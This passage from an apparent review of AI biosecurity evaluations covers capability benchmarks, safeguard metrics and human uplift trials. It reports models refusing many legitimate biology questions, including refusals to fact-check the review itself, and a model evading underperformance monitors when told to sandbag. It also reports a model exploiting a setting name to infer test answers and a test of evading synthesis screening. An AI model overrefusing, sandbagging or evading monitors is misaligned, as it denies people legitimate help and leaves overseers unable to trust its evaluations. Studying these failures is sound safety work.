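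The developers' other tests were often too opaque to interpret. In Anthropic's written trial, people using only the internet scored 25%, and the company set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times that score. The resulting threshold of 125% is hard to interpret because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. Anthropic was still the most open of the eight companies. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had given no clear threshold for any individual test, and xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no biological test results at all. Outsiders also could not compare companies, since nobody had reported how OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, would do in Anthropic's trial. Ho and Berg concluded that readers had to take most of the results on trust, from companies with a reason to under-report, because a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions.

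Their audit covers mid-2025, and some developers have published more since. Ho and Berg did not think the tests gave strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but they still judged that Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections, because the danger was plausible and hard to rule out. This shows the limits of the third position, since being unable to measure the gap does not justify delaying protections until someone can.

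Test developers accept much of this criticism. In *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, SecureBio concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is "poorly understood" but defends benchmarks on cost and speed. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop and much less to run on each new model, while a wet-lab trial large enough to be informative costs millions.

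SecureBio suggests estimating a conversion rate between benchmark scores and laboratory trial results. Researchers would record where volunteers in a trial went wrong and which mistakes the model helped them avoid, then find benchmark questions that test the same difficulties. If scores on those questions tracked the volunteers' success, they could be used in place of a trial when a new model came out. Vaccine researchers similarly use an easily measured immune response to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people. When the post appeared, SecureBio considered only one completed trial large enough to qualify, which is too few to estimate a conversion rate.

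### Measuring the delay in days

One way to avoid the problem of units is to measure the gap in days, from the appearance of a dangerous capability to the first tested safeguard against it. By the developers' own accounts, this delay was zero in 2025. But the result depends on which start and end dates are used, and for OpenAI different choices could give almost any number of days.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched a group of top-performing virologists on a troubleshooting test, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI first treated a model as High in July, so the delay measured from the test result was about three months. But OpenAI's system card for o3 had already described safeguards that included some adversarial testing for biological misuse, so if those count, there was no delay.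 If the delay is measured from when a model demonstrably helps novices in a wet lab, it had not begun by mid-2025, because the trial reported early in 2026 found no significant benefit from the models of that period.

A delay in days also leaves out how many people had access in the meantime and whether the safeguard kept working afterwards. For an open-weight model, the delay may never end. The measure works well for exposing bad planning. Most forecasters the Institute surveyed had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, so a government that timed its precautions by their forecasts would have been about five years late.

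### Uplift with safeguards on and off

A more direct approach is to compare what people can do with the guarded model, the unguarded model and no model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, so a value of 1 means the model gave no help. They recommend at least three groups: people using ordinary resources such as search engines, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-only group shows whether people added anything to the model's answer. Measuring how much safeguards protect would take one more group, because some people would need the guarded model and others the unguarded one.

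In an invented example, 10 in 100 volunteers complete a task using the internet, 30 in 100 with an unguarded model and 15 in 100 with the guarded version. U, the success rate with a model divided by the rate with the internet, is then 3 without safeguards and 1.5 with them. The safeguards have removed 15 of the 20 extra successes, or three-quarters. A year later, the internet figure is still 10, but a better model raises the unguarded figure to 50 and the guarded one to 20. The safeguards still remove three-quarters of the extra successes (30 of 40), but U for the guarded model has risen from 1.5 to 2. The safeguards have therefore kept pace if the measure is the share of help they remove, but not if it is how much the guarded model helps people. Real data would present the same ambiguity.

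Ratios also don't show absolute success rates, since U is 5 whether success rises from 10% to 50% or from one in a million to five in a million. If nobody succeeds unaided, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a reason for the highest level of scrutiny. That is a sensible alarm, but U would also be infinite if just one in a thousand volunteers using the model succeeded by luck and nobody succeeded without it.

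Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to do dangerous work, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. These tasks may never trigger the safeguards. Models with and without safeguards would then give the same help, and the trial would show no benefit from safeguards that might work well against a real attacker. Volunteers also have less reason than an attacker to keep trying after a refusal. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the laboratory trial reported early in 2026, used some models with their biological safeguards removed, so its results are evidence of how much models can help people, but the trial did not test the effect of the safeguards.

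Vaccaro and colleagues also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. Missing a real danger is worse here than raising a false alarm, which is what most experiments aim above all to avoid. They give a fivefold improvement as an example of such an effect, but that is lenient, since a trial designed around it could easily miss a doubling. Before calling a model safe, they would require researchers to show that any effect lay within limits set beforehand, not just to report "no significant difference."

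Few existing studies meet these standards, and companies use what Vaccaro and colleagues call "incompatible methodologies", so their results cannot be combined. A large trial also takes months, and companies release new models much faster than that. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting U for a new model from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials. This method is close to SecureBio's conversion rate and has the same weakness. It also can't predict differences between new models that all score near the top of the benchmark.

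### Forecasts of risk with and without safeguards

Forecasts avoid the problem of units because forecasters can state the effects of both better models and safeguards as changes in the same yearly risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test.

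The Institute then asked how safeguards would change the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a particular live virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. With two protective measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, which means the measures removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. One measure protected models against jailbreaks and required that frontier models not be open-weight. The other was compulsory synthesis screening of customers and their orders in the major economies. The 0.4% applies to both measures together, so it does not show how much the model safeguards would achieve alone. It also assumes rules that did not exist when the experts answered and that were much stronger than the voluntary regime companies operate, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that safeguards can cancel out the risk from AI.

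The experts' median risk estimate was slightly lower for a world in which half of all non-experts can make a live virus than for one in which a model does well on a test, though the first sounds far more dangerous. Medians for separate questions need not be consistent, and with 46 experts the difference may be noise. But the experts may also not have had a settled view of how capability leads to risk.

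A later survey by the same Institute gives more reason for doubt. AI had by then matched the virologists, so if the earlier answers were taken literally, the baseline should have been near 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about 2028 in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, and the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, and the question was slightly broader because it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Some respondents may not have known about the test result. But the most natural reading is that people expect a milestone to change the risk more than they later think it did.

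The later survey was mainly meant to test whether the forecasters could predict the result of the Active Site trial. Their median forecast was that 27% of novices with access to models would complete the three core laboratory tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a future trial in which models raised success fivefold, they only about doubled their estimate of the outbreak risk.

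Parry and colleagues counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, so part of the 0.3% is a risk that no safeguard on a chatbot would affect. The forecasters also disagreed widely. The middle half of their first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range, which narrowed noticeably after they saw the trial's result and one another's answers. Closer agreement does not show that the forecasts are accurate, and they are almost impossible to check, because a 2028 without such an epidemic would be consistent with both a forecast of 0.3% and one of 1.5%.

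### Burden, selectivity and who deserves the credit

Measuring protection alone is easier than measuring the gap, but still harder than it looks. Developers and testers often report a refusal rate, but a model that refuses every request would score perfectly. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) replaces the refusal rate with two numbers and a method for working out which safeguard produced them. "Uplift" in the title means changes in benchmark results when access conditions change, rather than its usual meaning of improvements in what people can do.

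Mahato considers a model with two layers of protection. The company that provides the model may refuse a request outright. Otherwise, an added control reads the request, the draft answer or both, then allows the answer, attaches a warning, removes part of the answer or refuses. Anything other than allowing the answer counts as an intervention, so "blocked" here includes warnings and partial answers.

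- Burden, B, is the share of legitimate requests that are blocked.
- Selectivity, S, is the share of dual-use requests blocked minus the share of matched benign requests blocked. Each benign request is on the same topic as its dual-use partner but carries less risk.

A system that blocks everything has a selectivity of zero, and so does one that blocks nothing. Burden tells them apart.

To assign credit, let P be 1 if the provider refuses a request and 0 if it does not, and let D be 1 if the added control intervenes on a request that reaches it. The final outcome I is then:

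I = P + (1 − P) × D

The factor (1 − P) is there because the control never sees a request that the provider has refused. Averaging this over the dual-use requests and over the benign ones, and subtracting, splits selectivity into two parts that add up exactly:

S = S(provider) + S(added)

S(provider) is the provider's refusal rate on dual-use requests minus its refusal rate on benign ones. S(added) is the same difference for the share of requests that the provider let through and the added control then blocked. The added control cannot reverse a refusal, so the total burden is at least the provider's share. If the provider's share alone exceeds the permitted burden, no setting of the added control can bring the system within the limit.

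In this invented example, the system blocks 70% of dual-use requests and 50% of the matched benign ones, and the benign ones are the legitimate requests that count towards burden:

| | Dual-use requests blocked | Benign requests blocked | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the provider | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| By the added control | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| In total | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

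The selectivity of 20 points shows that the system distinguishes the two groups to some extent. It still fails badly, because it blocks half of the legitimate requests and the limit on burden is 20%. All the selectivity comes from the provider, and the added control only increases the burden. Without the control, the system would still fail, since the provider's 40% is already twice the limit. A system that blocked 30% of dual-use requests and 10% of benign ones would have the same selectivity and pass, but it would let 70% of the dual-use requests through. Evaluating a system therefore also requires a third number, the share of dangerous requests that it misses.

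### What Mahato found

Mahato's exploratory tests of four models and six added controls on 562 public tasks show that a block rate can be misleading. One simple control that read only the draft answers blocked 97.7% of legitimate questions (counting provider refusals), but its selectivity was −8 points because it blocked benign requests more often than dual-use ones. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of the legitimate questions without any added control, so no added control could have met a 20% limit on blocking such questions with those models.

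For the main test, Mahato set the rules in advance and paired each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with each of three added controls. A combination passed if its burden was at most 20% and its selectivity was above zero, after allowing for statistical uncertainty in both. Two of the six combinations passed, both using Opus, with selectivities of 51.1 and 55.3 points. On final results alone, two of the added controls appear to work.

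Before any control ran, Opus had refused all 47 dual-use requests and 21 of the 47 matched benign ones, a selectivity of 55.3 points. One control added nothing, and the other lowered selectivity by 4.3 points because it sometimes returned unusable output, which counted against it under Mahato's rules. This does not show that the controls were useless, because Opus had already refused every dual-use request and left them no opportunity to add selectivity. On Gemini, which refused nothing itself, the two controls that met the burden limit added 6.4 and 2.1 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

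One combination passed despite blocking 21 of 47 benign requests because Mahato measured burden in this test on ordinary laboratory questions. On a held-out set of those questions, the two passing combinations blocked 3.7% and none. A safeguard can therefore barely inconvenience most biologists and still be a serious nuisance to those whose work is close to a dangerous subject.

Mahato then tested the same two combinations on 104 new pairs, applying the 20% limit to the matched benign requests. Both remained selective, at 48.1 and 61.5 points, but they exceeded the limit by blocking 40.4% and 29.8% of the benign requests. Opus alone blocked 29.8%, so no adjustment to the controls could have brought either combination under the limit. An attempt to repeat the test with another provider's model could not start because the model was unavailable.

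SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also reports that the models best at refusing dangerous requests refused more permitted ones, mostly on subjects closely related to dangerous knowledge. Turner ran into this problem when he used a group of Claude agents to fact-check his review. He met refusals from nearly every model he tried and finished the checking by hand.

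Mahato does not claim that any of this reduces biological risk. Adding a warning or cutting an answer counts as an intervention, but the dangerous part may still be there. Mahato tested whether three AI models could judge what remained by giving them pairs of answers with known, harmless changes. The models had to identify the direction of the change correctly at least 90% of the time, but their scores ranged from 36.1% to 59.4%. In a follow-up, Mahato got better results by asking about one feature at a time and requiring the answer "more", "less" or "same", but they were still not good enough to support claims about content.

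The labels are another limitation. The 104 new pairs came from a public collection in which a model expanded 30 handwritten questions and automated checks validated the results, so "should refuse" reflects the collection's labels rather than the judgment of biosecurity experts. The study also had no human participants and did not measure what a user could do with the answers that got through. The formulas hold for any system because they are only accounting, but the percentages apply to a few models and deliberately simple controls, and Mahato does not extend them to the classifiers that companies use in their products.

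### What the answers that get through are worth

Burden and selectivity, even if measured perfectly, describe only the safeguards. The danger also depends on how useful each harmful answer they miss is, so a skilled model that gives few harmful answers may be less dangerous than a weaker one that gives them all.

In a second invented example, people send 100 harmful requests to each of two models. The skilled model answers 5, and each answer adds 10 units of danger, for a total of 50. The weaker model answers all 100, and each answer adds 1 unit, for a total of 100. The weaker model is then twice as dangerous, although it would score lower on every capability test. The skilled model becomes the more dangerous one if each of its answers adds more than 20 units.

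The comparison assumes that danger grows steadily with the number and quality of answers, but danger may instead jump once a model is skilled enough. If help is worthless below some level of skill, 100 answers from the weaker model could add nothing. SecureBio warns of such jumps and gives the example of AI programming tools, whose use rose sharply as soon as they became good enough for many real tasks. The comparison also assumes that equally capable and determined people send the same requests to both models, but serious attackers might prefer the more skilled one.

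How the 5% of safeguard failures are spread matters as much as the rate itself. If one user in twenty has a universal jailbreak and the rest get nothing, the average is still 5%, but that user has a skilled model with no safeguards. If the failures are random, a user who makes 20 separate attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰), unless account monitoring intervenes first. One answer may be of little use to someone whose project needs dozens. Comparing the skilled model with the weaker one also treats them as alternatives, but an attacker can use both. Where the weaker model is already freely available, any answers that get past the skilled model's safeguards add to the existing danger.

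*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could replace such invented units with estimates. The developer first estimates the expected harm if it does not release its model, then the harm if it releases the model without safeguards. Testers measure how much extra effort the safeguards would require of an attacker, and the developer uses the result to lower the second estimate. The lowered estimate minus the no-release estimate is the risk the model adds. This measures capability and protection in the same unit, so safeguards are "falling behind" if the added risk is rising or has passed a limit the developer set beforehand. Testing continues after release, since more people will then be looking for weaknesses.

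This method is the best answer to the claim that capability and safeguards cannot be compared, but its results are only as reliable as its inputs. Clymer and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical developer and a single route to harm by novices, and they leave out open-weight models. Several inputs are experts' judgements about how people would behave and how likely they would be to succeed. In the Active Site trial, the median forecast of novices' success with a model's help was about five times too high. An error of that size in one input could easily change whether the estimated risk fell above or below the limit.

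## What tests of the models show

Testers can measure how quickly models are improving at biology, even though they have no way to convert scores into a level of danger. Up to 2025, models improved so fast that many question sets became too easy to measure further progress. Since then, the pace has varied by task. By early December 2026, models had improved steeply at biology done on a computer and steadily at virology troubleshooting, but had made little progress at predicting how new biological designs behave.

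### Question sets that models have outgrown

Early tests were mostly multiple-choice. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024, uses questions on biology, chemistry and computer security as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. GPT-4 got about 82% of the biology questions right that year, which left little room to measure later progress.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also uses open-ended questions, whose answers are harder to guess. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models first matched the institute's PhD-level experts on such questions in 2024 and had since exceeded the experts' score by up to 60%. A 60% lead would mean scoring 64 where experts scored 40. In troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the lead was up to 90%.

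FutureHouse, a research organisation that wants to automate science, built a benchmark to test models on research tasks instead of recall. The benchmark, *LAB-Bench* (Rodriques, 2024), has 2,457 questions in eight categories. In the part called ProtocolQA, each question adds a serious mistake to a published laboratory procedure and describes the failed result, and the model has to find the fix. OpenAI rewrote 108 of these questions so that models must write an answer instead of choosing one.

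The rewritten ProtocolQA is one of four tests OpenAI uses for its High level in biology. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, OpenAI compared the model with experts on all four:

| Test | Who set the expert mark | Expert mark | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
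| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench, written answers | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On three of the tests, the mark is roughly the score that only the top fifth of the experts beat. On the tacit-knowledge test, it is the score the experts' most common answer to each question would earn.

OpenAI thinks models may have reached the highest practical score on the tacit-knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench, and is considering retiring both. A score of 48% could be near that maximum if some answers are disputable or depend on how one particular laboratory works, because even a biologist with perfect knowledge would then score well below 100%.

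Astra did worse than strong experts on well-known published procedures but better than experts on TroubleshootingBench, whose 156 questions come from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. Memorised answers can't explain this, because they would have helped with the published procedures. The difference may come from the expert panels, since both were small and scientists troubleshooting another laboratory's private procedure are working outside their own routine. The TroubleshootingBench result is therefore weaker evidence that Astra outperforms experts than it seems.

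The scores also depend on how refusals are counted. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra got 38 right and refused or only partly answered another 16. OpenAI counts those 16 as correct as a precaution, which gives 54 out of 60, or 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of its own tests, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra's unadjusted score of 38 out of 60, or 63%, is below the expert mark, while both adjusted scores are above it.

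OpenAI's method of adjusting scores also distorts the trend, because it can make a more cautious model look better at biology. Astra's adjusted scores jumped because it refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI attributes most of the increase to safety training rather than greater ability.

### Virology troubleshooting

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) shows the clearest trend, because SecureBio has run the same questions on successive models. The version OpenAI uses has 322 questions. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

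OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in April 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's tests before its September 2026 release, a gain of 14 points in about 17 months. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, a gain of another three points in less than three months. The last gain may be partly noise, since four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards ranged from about 59% to 62%, but nothing in these figures suggests a plateau. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's chart, so at least two companies have models that score this high.

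The strict marking makes the lead over the virologists look larger than gentler marking would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every question has six statements and that a virologist judges each one correctly 78% of the time, independently of the others. The virologist would get 0.78⁶, or about 23%, of the questions right. A model that judged each statement correctly 92% of the time would get 0.92⁶, or about 61%. A 14-point lead on single statements therefore produces a score well over twice as high on whole questions. There is still a case for strict marking, because one wrong piece of advice can ruin an experiment even if the rest is right.

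SecureBio has also written an updated version of the test that is harder to answer by shortcut. Astra scored 57.7% on it and GPT-6.2 Astra about 61%, almost the same as on the original. This suggests that the high scores did not come mainly from clues in the wording.

### Biology done on a computer

Models have improved fastest on tasks that need only data, software and time. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes 129 problems in computational biology. Each consists of a messy dataset and a question that the model must answer by choosing and carrying out its own analysis. OpenAI simulated the data, so it knows the right answers and can check that plausible but mistaken analyses fail. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours.

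GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, solved 28.7% of the problems, nearly six times as many as GPT-5.2, which came out about seven months earlier. OpenAI expected that at this pace models might exhaust the set by the end of 2026. Some of the progress depends on how much computing the user pays for. At its lowest reasoning setting, Sol solved fewer than 10%. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed the problems, thought most of the models failed because they were not cautious enough about faults in the data.

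SecureBio saw a similar rise when it had AI agents rebuild published biological AI tools from the scientific papers alone. OpenAI reports that, on the same six tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 69% of the original tools' performance and a version of Astra without safeguards reached 83%. GPT-6.2 Astra, also without safeguards, ranged from 78% to 107% depending on the task, sometimes outperforming the original. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could, within the time and computing allowed, generate "designable" proteins, roughly meaning shapes that a real protein could be expected to fold into.

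Models are not improving at every computer-based skill. In SecureBio's test of whether agents without safeguards can get past synthesis screening, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.6%, Astra 72.8% and GPT-6.2 Astra 69.8%. One of Astra's responses was the first to get full marks, but SecureBio's experts doubted its efficiency and reliability and were unsure whether it would work in practice.

Cheaper models now get high scores too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High in biology, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

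### Predicting how new designs behave

To create a new threat, an attacker would need to predict, at least roughly, what an altered piece of biology will do, as well as analyse and troubleshoot. OpenAI uses harmless stand-ins to test this ability when assessing whether a model reaches its Critical level. In September 2026 it kept one older test and added three based on unpublished laboratory results, which a model can't have memorised.

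| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, best version | OpenAI's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered gene-therapy carriers assemble | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein's function | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well viruses enter different animals' cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How viruses of bacteria evolve (lower is better) | not given | 12.58 | 9.40 |

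The four scales are not comparable. In the first row, a score of 1 means the model ranked all the carriers correctly, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance. A simple baseline using a freely available protein model scores 0.288. In the second row, 1 means the model predicted every measurement exactly.

Astra did not reach any of the four thresholds, and only the protein test shows a clear gain over Sol. The thresholds are rough. OpenAI set those for the three new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says choosing them was difficult. A score just below or above a threshold, such as 0.59 or 0.61, would not prove that a model is safe or dangerous.

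Only two months separate Sol from Astra, a short time in which to detect a plateau in biology, but in that time OpenAI's models moved from High to Critical in cybersecurity. The contrast between the two fields persisted in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 scored slightly lower on the High biology tests and slightly higher overall on the Critical ones. The same release included OpenAI's most capable models for cybersecurity and the first it had offered to the public at its High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

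The by-product argument therefore seems to hold for biological tasks that resemble programming or data analysis, but much less for tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge of how living material behaves.

SecureBio similarly found mixed changes in GPT-6.2 Astra and no clear step up overall. Besides its gain on the VCT, the model did modestly better on a test about human pathogens. It did worse on molecular biology and on World-Class Biology, a test of highly specialised knowledge on which it had already scored 61.6% to Sol's 67.6%. All of these scores were still far above the median expert's.

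OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also introduces several exploratory tests, which Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes:

- Bio-Probe tests whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.
- EUREKA-Bench requires a model to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology. OpenAI grades a method's accuracy separately from its novelty, since a new idea that doesn't work is of little use.
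- A test by Sequitur Research measures how much of a laboratory project, one that would take several weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out in simulation. The model had to modify three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, all without human steering.

These tests come closer to real research than a quiz does, but they can't yet show a trend. Bio-Probe also covers only 21 results, so a model that got 16 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 89%. The laboratory test is a simulation that assumes an advanced, well-resourced facility and includes only the mishaps its designers thought of. OpenAI has not decided what result on this test would be worrying.

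The most direct evidence about new threats comes from two leading experts in pandemic science, whom OpenAI invited to use a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They tried to elicit dangerous ideas that are not public, using short, open-ended prompts as an attacker with no specialised knowledge might. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". It struggled to combine known concepts into anything creative or new.

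That is reassuring about what the model produces for someone who doesn't know what to ask for. It is much weaker evidence about what a specialist could get from it with detailed questions over several weeks, and the Critical level partly covers help for experts. The finding also rests on the judgement of two people, and OpenAI has good reason not to publish the details others would need to check it.

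### Routine laboratory judgement

Most laboratory work is routine. A biologist looks at a blurry image or an odd reading, decides what it means and chooses what to do next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench in November 2026 to test models on this kind of work. Its 100 tasks require a model to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that tests built from the figures in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations of everyday work.

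MIT Technology Review's Chinese partner DeepTech reports that OpenAI and Ligo, a company that designs enzymes, drew the tasks from real experiments. The material includes pictures of gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope images and instrument readings. Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still found kinds of routine data that models handle poorly.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) is a smaller test that shows more precisely what goes wrong. Its 20 tasks come from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics laboratories. It is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench. In each task, the model gets the records available when the laboratory had to make a decision, and must commit to a next step. The test then marks the model's answer on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

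GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came last of the five models with 18.4%. On average, the models met 47% of the criteria for stating what a measurement was, but only 21% of those for choosing, committing or ranking. All five failed every time on the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

In one task, all five models misread a routine quality check. The laboratory had compared two methods of preparing a sample, and the models chose the one with the larger main peak, overlooking signs in the same trace that some of the DNA remained uncut. When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling Astra to consider the whole trace, Astra chose the same method as the laboratory.

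Astra received similar hints on five decisions that every model had got wrong. Each hint pointed to evidence Astra already had, without giving the answer. Astra then got all five decisions right, and its average score on those tasks rose from about 33% to 64%. The models therefore have more biological knowledge than they use. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and Astra attempted each hinted task only once.

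If the result holds up, the models may help trained biologists more than novices, because a biologist may be able to supply the missing sentence and a novice usually can't. Reilly and colleagues work for Gamow Labs, which sells this kind of test data and so gains from showing that models need more of it. Matching the laboratory's decision is also an imperfect standard, because another choice may have worked just as well.

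Models sometimes propose very good experiments. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times as efficient. This single success on a harmless task shows what a model can do when people can try its suggestions and measure the results, but not how often its first suggestion is right.

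*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined volunteers' conversations with models in the Active Site trial. The mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice, even though o3 had outscored nearly all the virologists on the VCT that spring. Test scores from 2025 therefore overstated how reliable models were in use. By 2026, models had become more accurate in their practical advice as well as on tests.

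### Whether the scores form a trend

Rising scores are good evidence of growing capability only if the test, the marking and the conditions have stayed the same, which is rare in biology. During 2026 OpenAI introduced GeneBench-Pro, BioBasicsBench, Bio-Probe, EUREKA-Bench and three new Critical tests. Its staff also worked on a set of 750 expert-written tasks, which Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, present as closer to real research than most existing tests. New tests are necessary when models score near the maximum on old ones, but the scores can't be compared directly, partly because developers write new questions that current models find hard. A fall from 90% on an old set to 30% on its replacement therefore doesn't show whether models have improved.

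A single test can change from one report to the next. OpenAI's comparisons use recent versions of its older models, so the score it gives for an old model may differ slightly from the one it published at release. Developers also leave out details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports from spring 2025 against a list of good reporting practices. The report on o3 at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19. A difference of a few points between companies' scores may therefore reflect how they ran the test.

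Contamination, where a model has seen the questions or answers during training, inflates scores. Testers usually guard against it by using unpublished data, but the test itself can also leak information. In one of the two Critical tests that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bound to a target, without being told that only one did. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one from the name of a computer setting, which included "single_true".

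On that test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero, although anyone who knew there was one right answer could have scored about 20% by guessing. The drop to zero probably had more to do with how many candidates Astra chose than with any loss of biological knowledge.

The other retired test involved designing DNA to attract particular proteins. Astra beat a simple, freely available design tool only 11% of the time. OpenAI dropped the test because a computer model scored the designs, so as AI improves, it could score higher by learning to copy that model's mistakes without getting better at real biology.

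### Models that underperform on purpose

Scores can also be too low because a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raised this possibility for GPT-6.2's biology results, though he worries more about sandbagging in general than about those scores. He notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than its predecessor did.

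The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, already often mentioned being evaluated. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found such mentions in 41% of Astra's samples at one high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5 at the first setting. OpenAI also found that Astra, when told to underperform, seemed able to do so in ways that escaped monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance.

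These findings show that Astra can hold back, but they don't show that it did so in biology. Apollo's tests concerned deception and sabotage, and in the other experiment the model was following instructions. The UK AI Security Institute looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none. GPT-6.2's slight decline on the High tests could also have more ordinary causes, such as noise or questions that no longer measure ability well.

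OpenAI ran most of the Critical tests on versions of Astra trained not to refuse, and these versions scored about the same as the ordinary model. Refusals are therefore unlikely to explain the low scores. Sandbagging remains possible, because a model can answer every question and still deliberately answer poorly.

Sandbagging doesn't cast doubt on the high scores behind the High classification, because a model can't demonstrate knowledge of virology that it lacks. But it could undermine the decision that Astra is not Critical, which rests on low scores that a capable model could produce on purpose. The tests behind that decision use unpublished laboratory data, which keeps a model from scoring higher than it should but doesn't stop it from scoring lower.

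## What trials with people show

Even when a chatbot outscores virologists on a test, its user still has to ask useful questions, notice wrong answers and do the work. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps its users, usually by comparing people who have a model and the internet with people who have the internet alone. In the earliest trials, participants only wrote plans. In later ones, they solved exam-style problems and then did real laboratory work. So far, models have helped novices a lot with answering questions on a computer and much less, possibly not at all, with completing laboratory work.

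### Written plans

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published one of the first trials in January 2024. Small groups of experts, students and novices played attackers and wrote plans. Some groups had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. Groups with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only groups, and groups with the other scored slightly higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. Novices with models still wrote plans with major flaws. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to answer, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their capability.

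OpenAI published a trial the same month, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students who had some biology training. They used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant.

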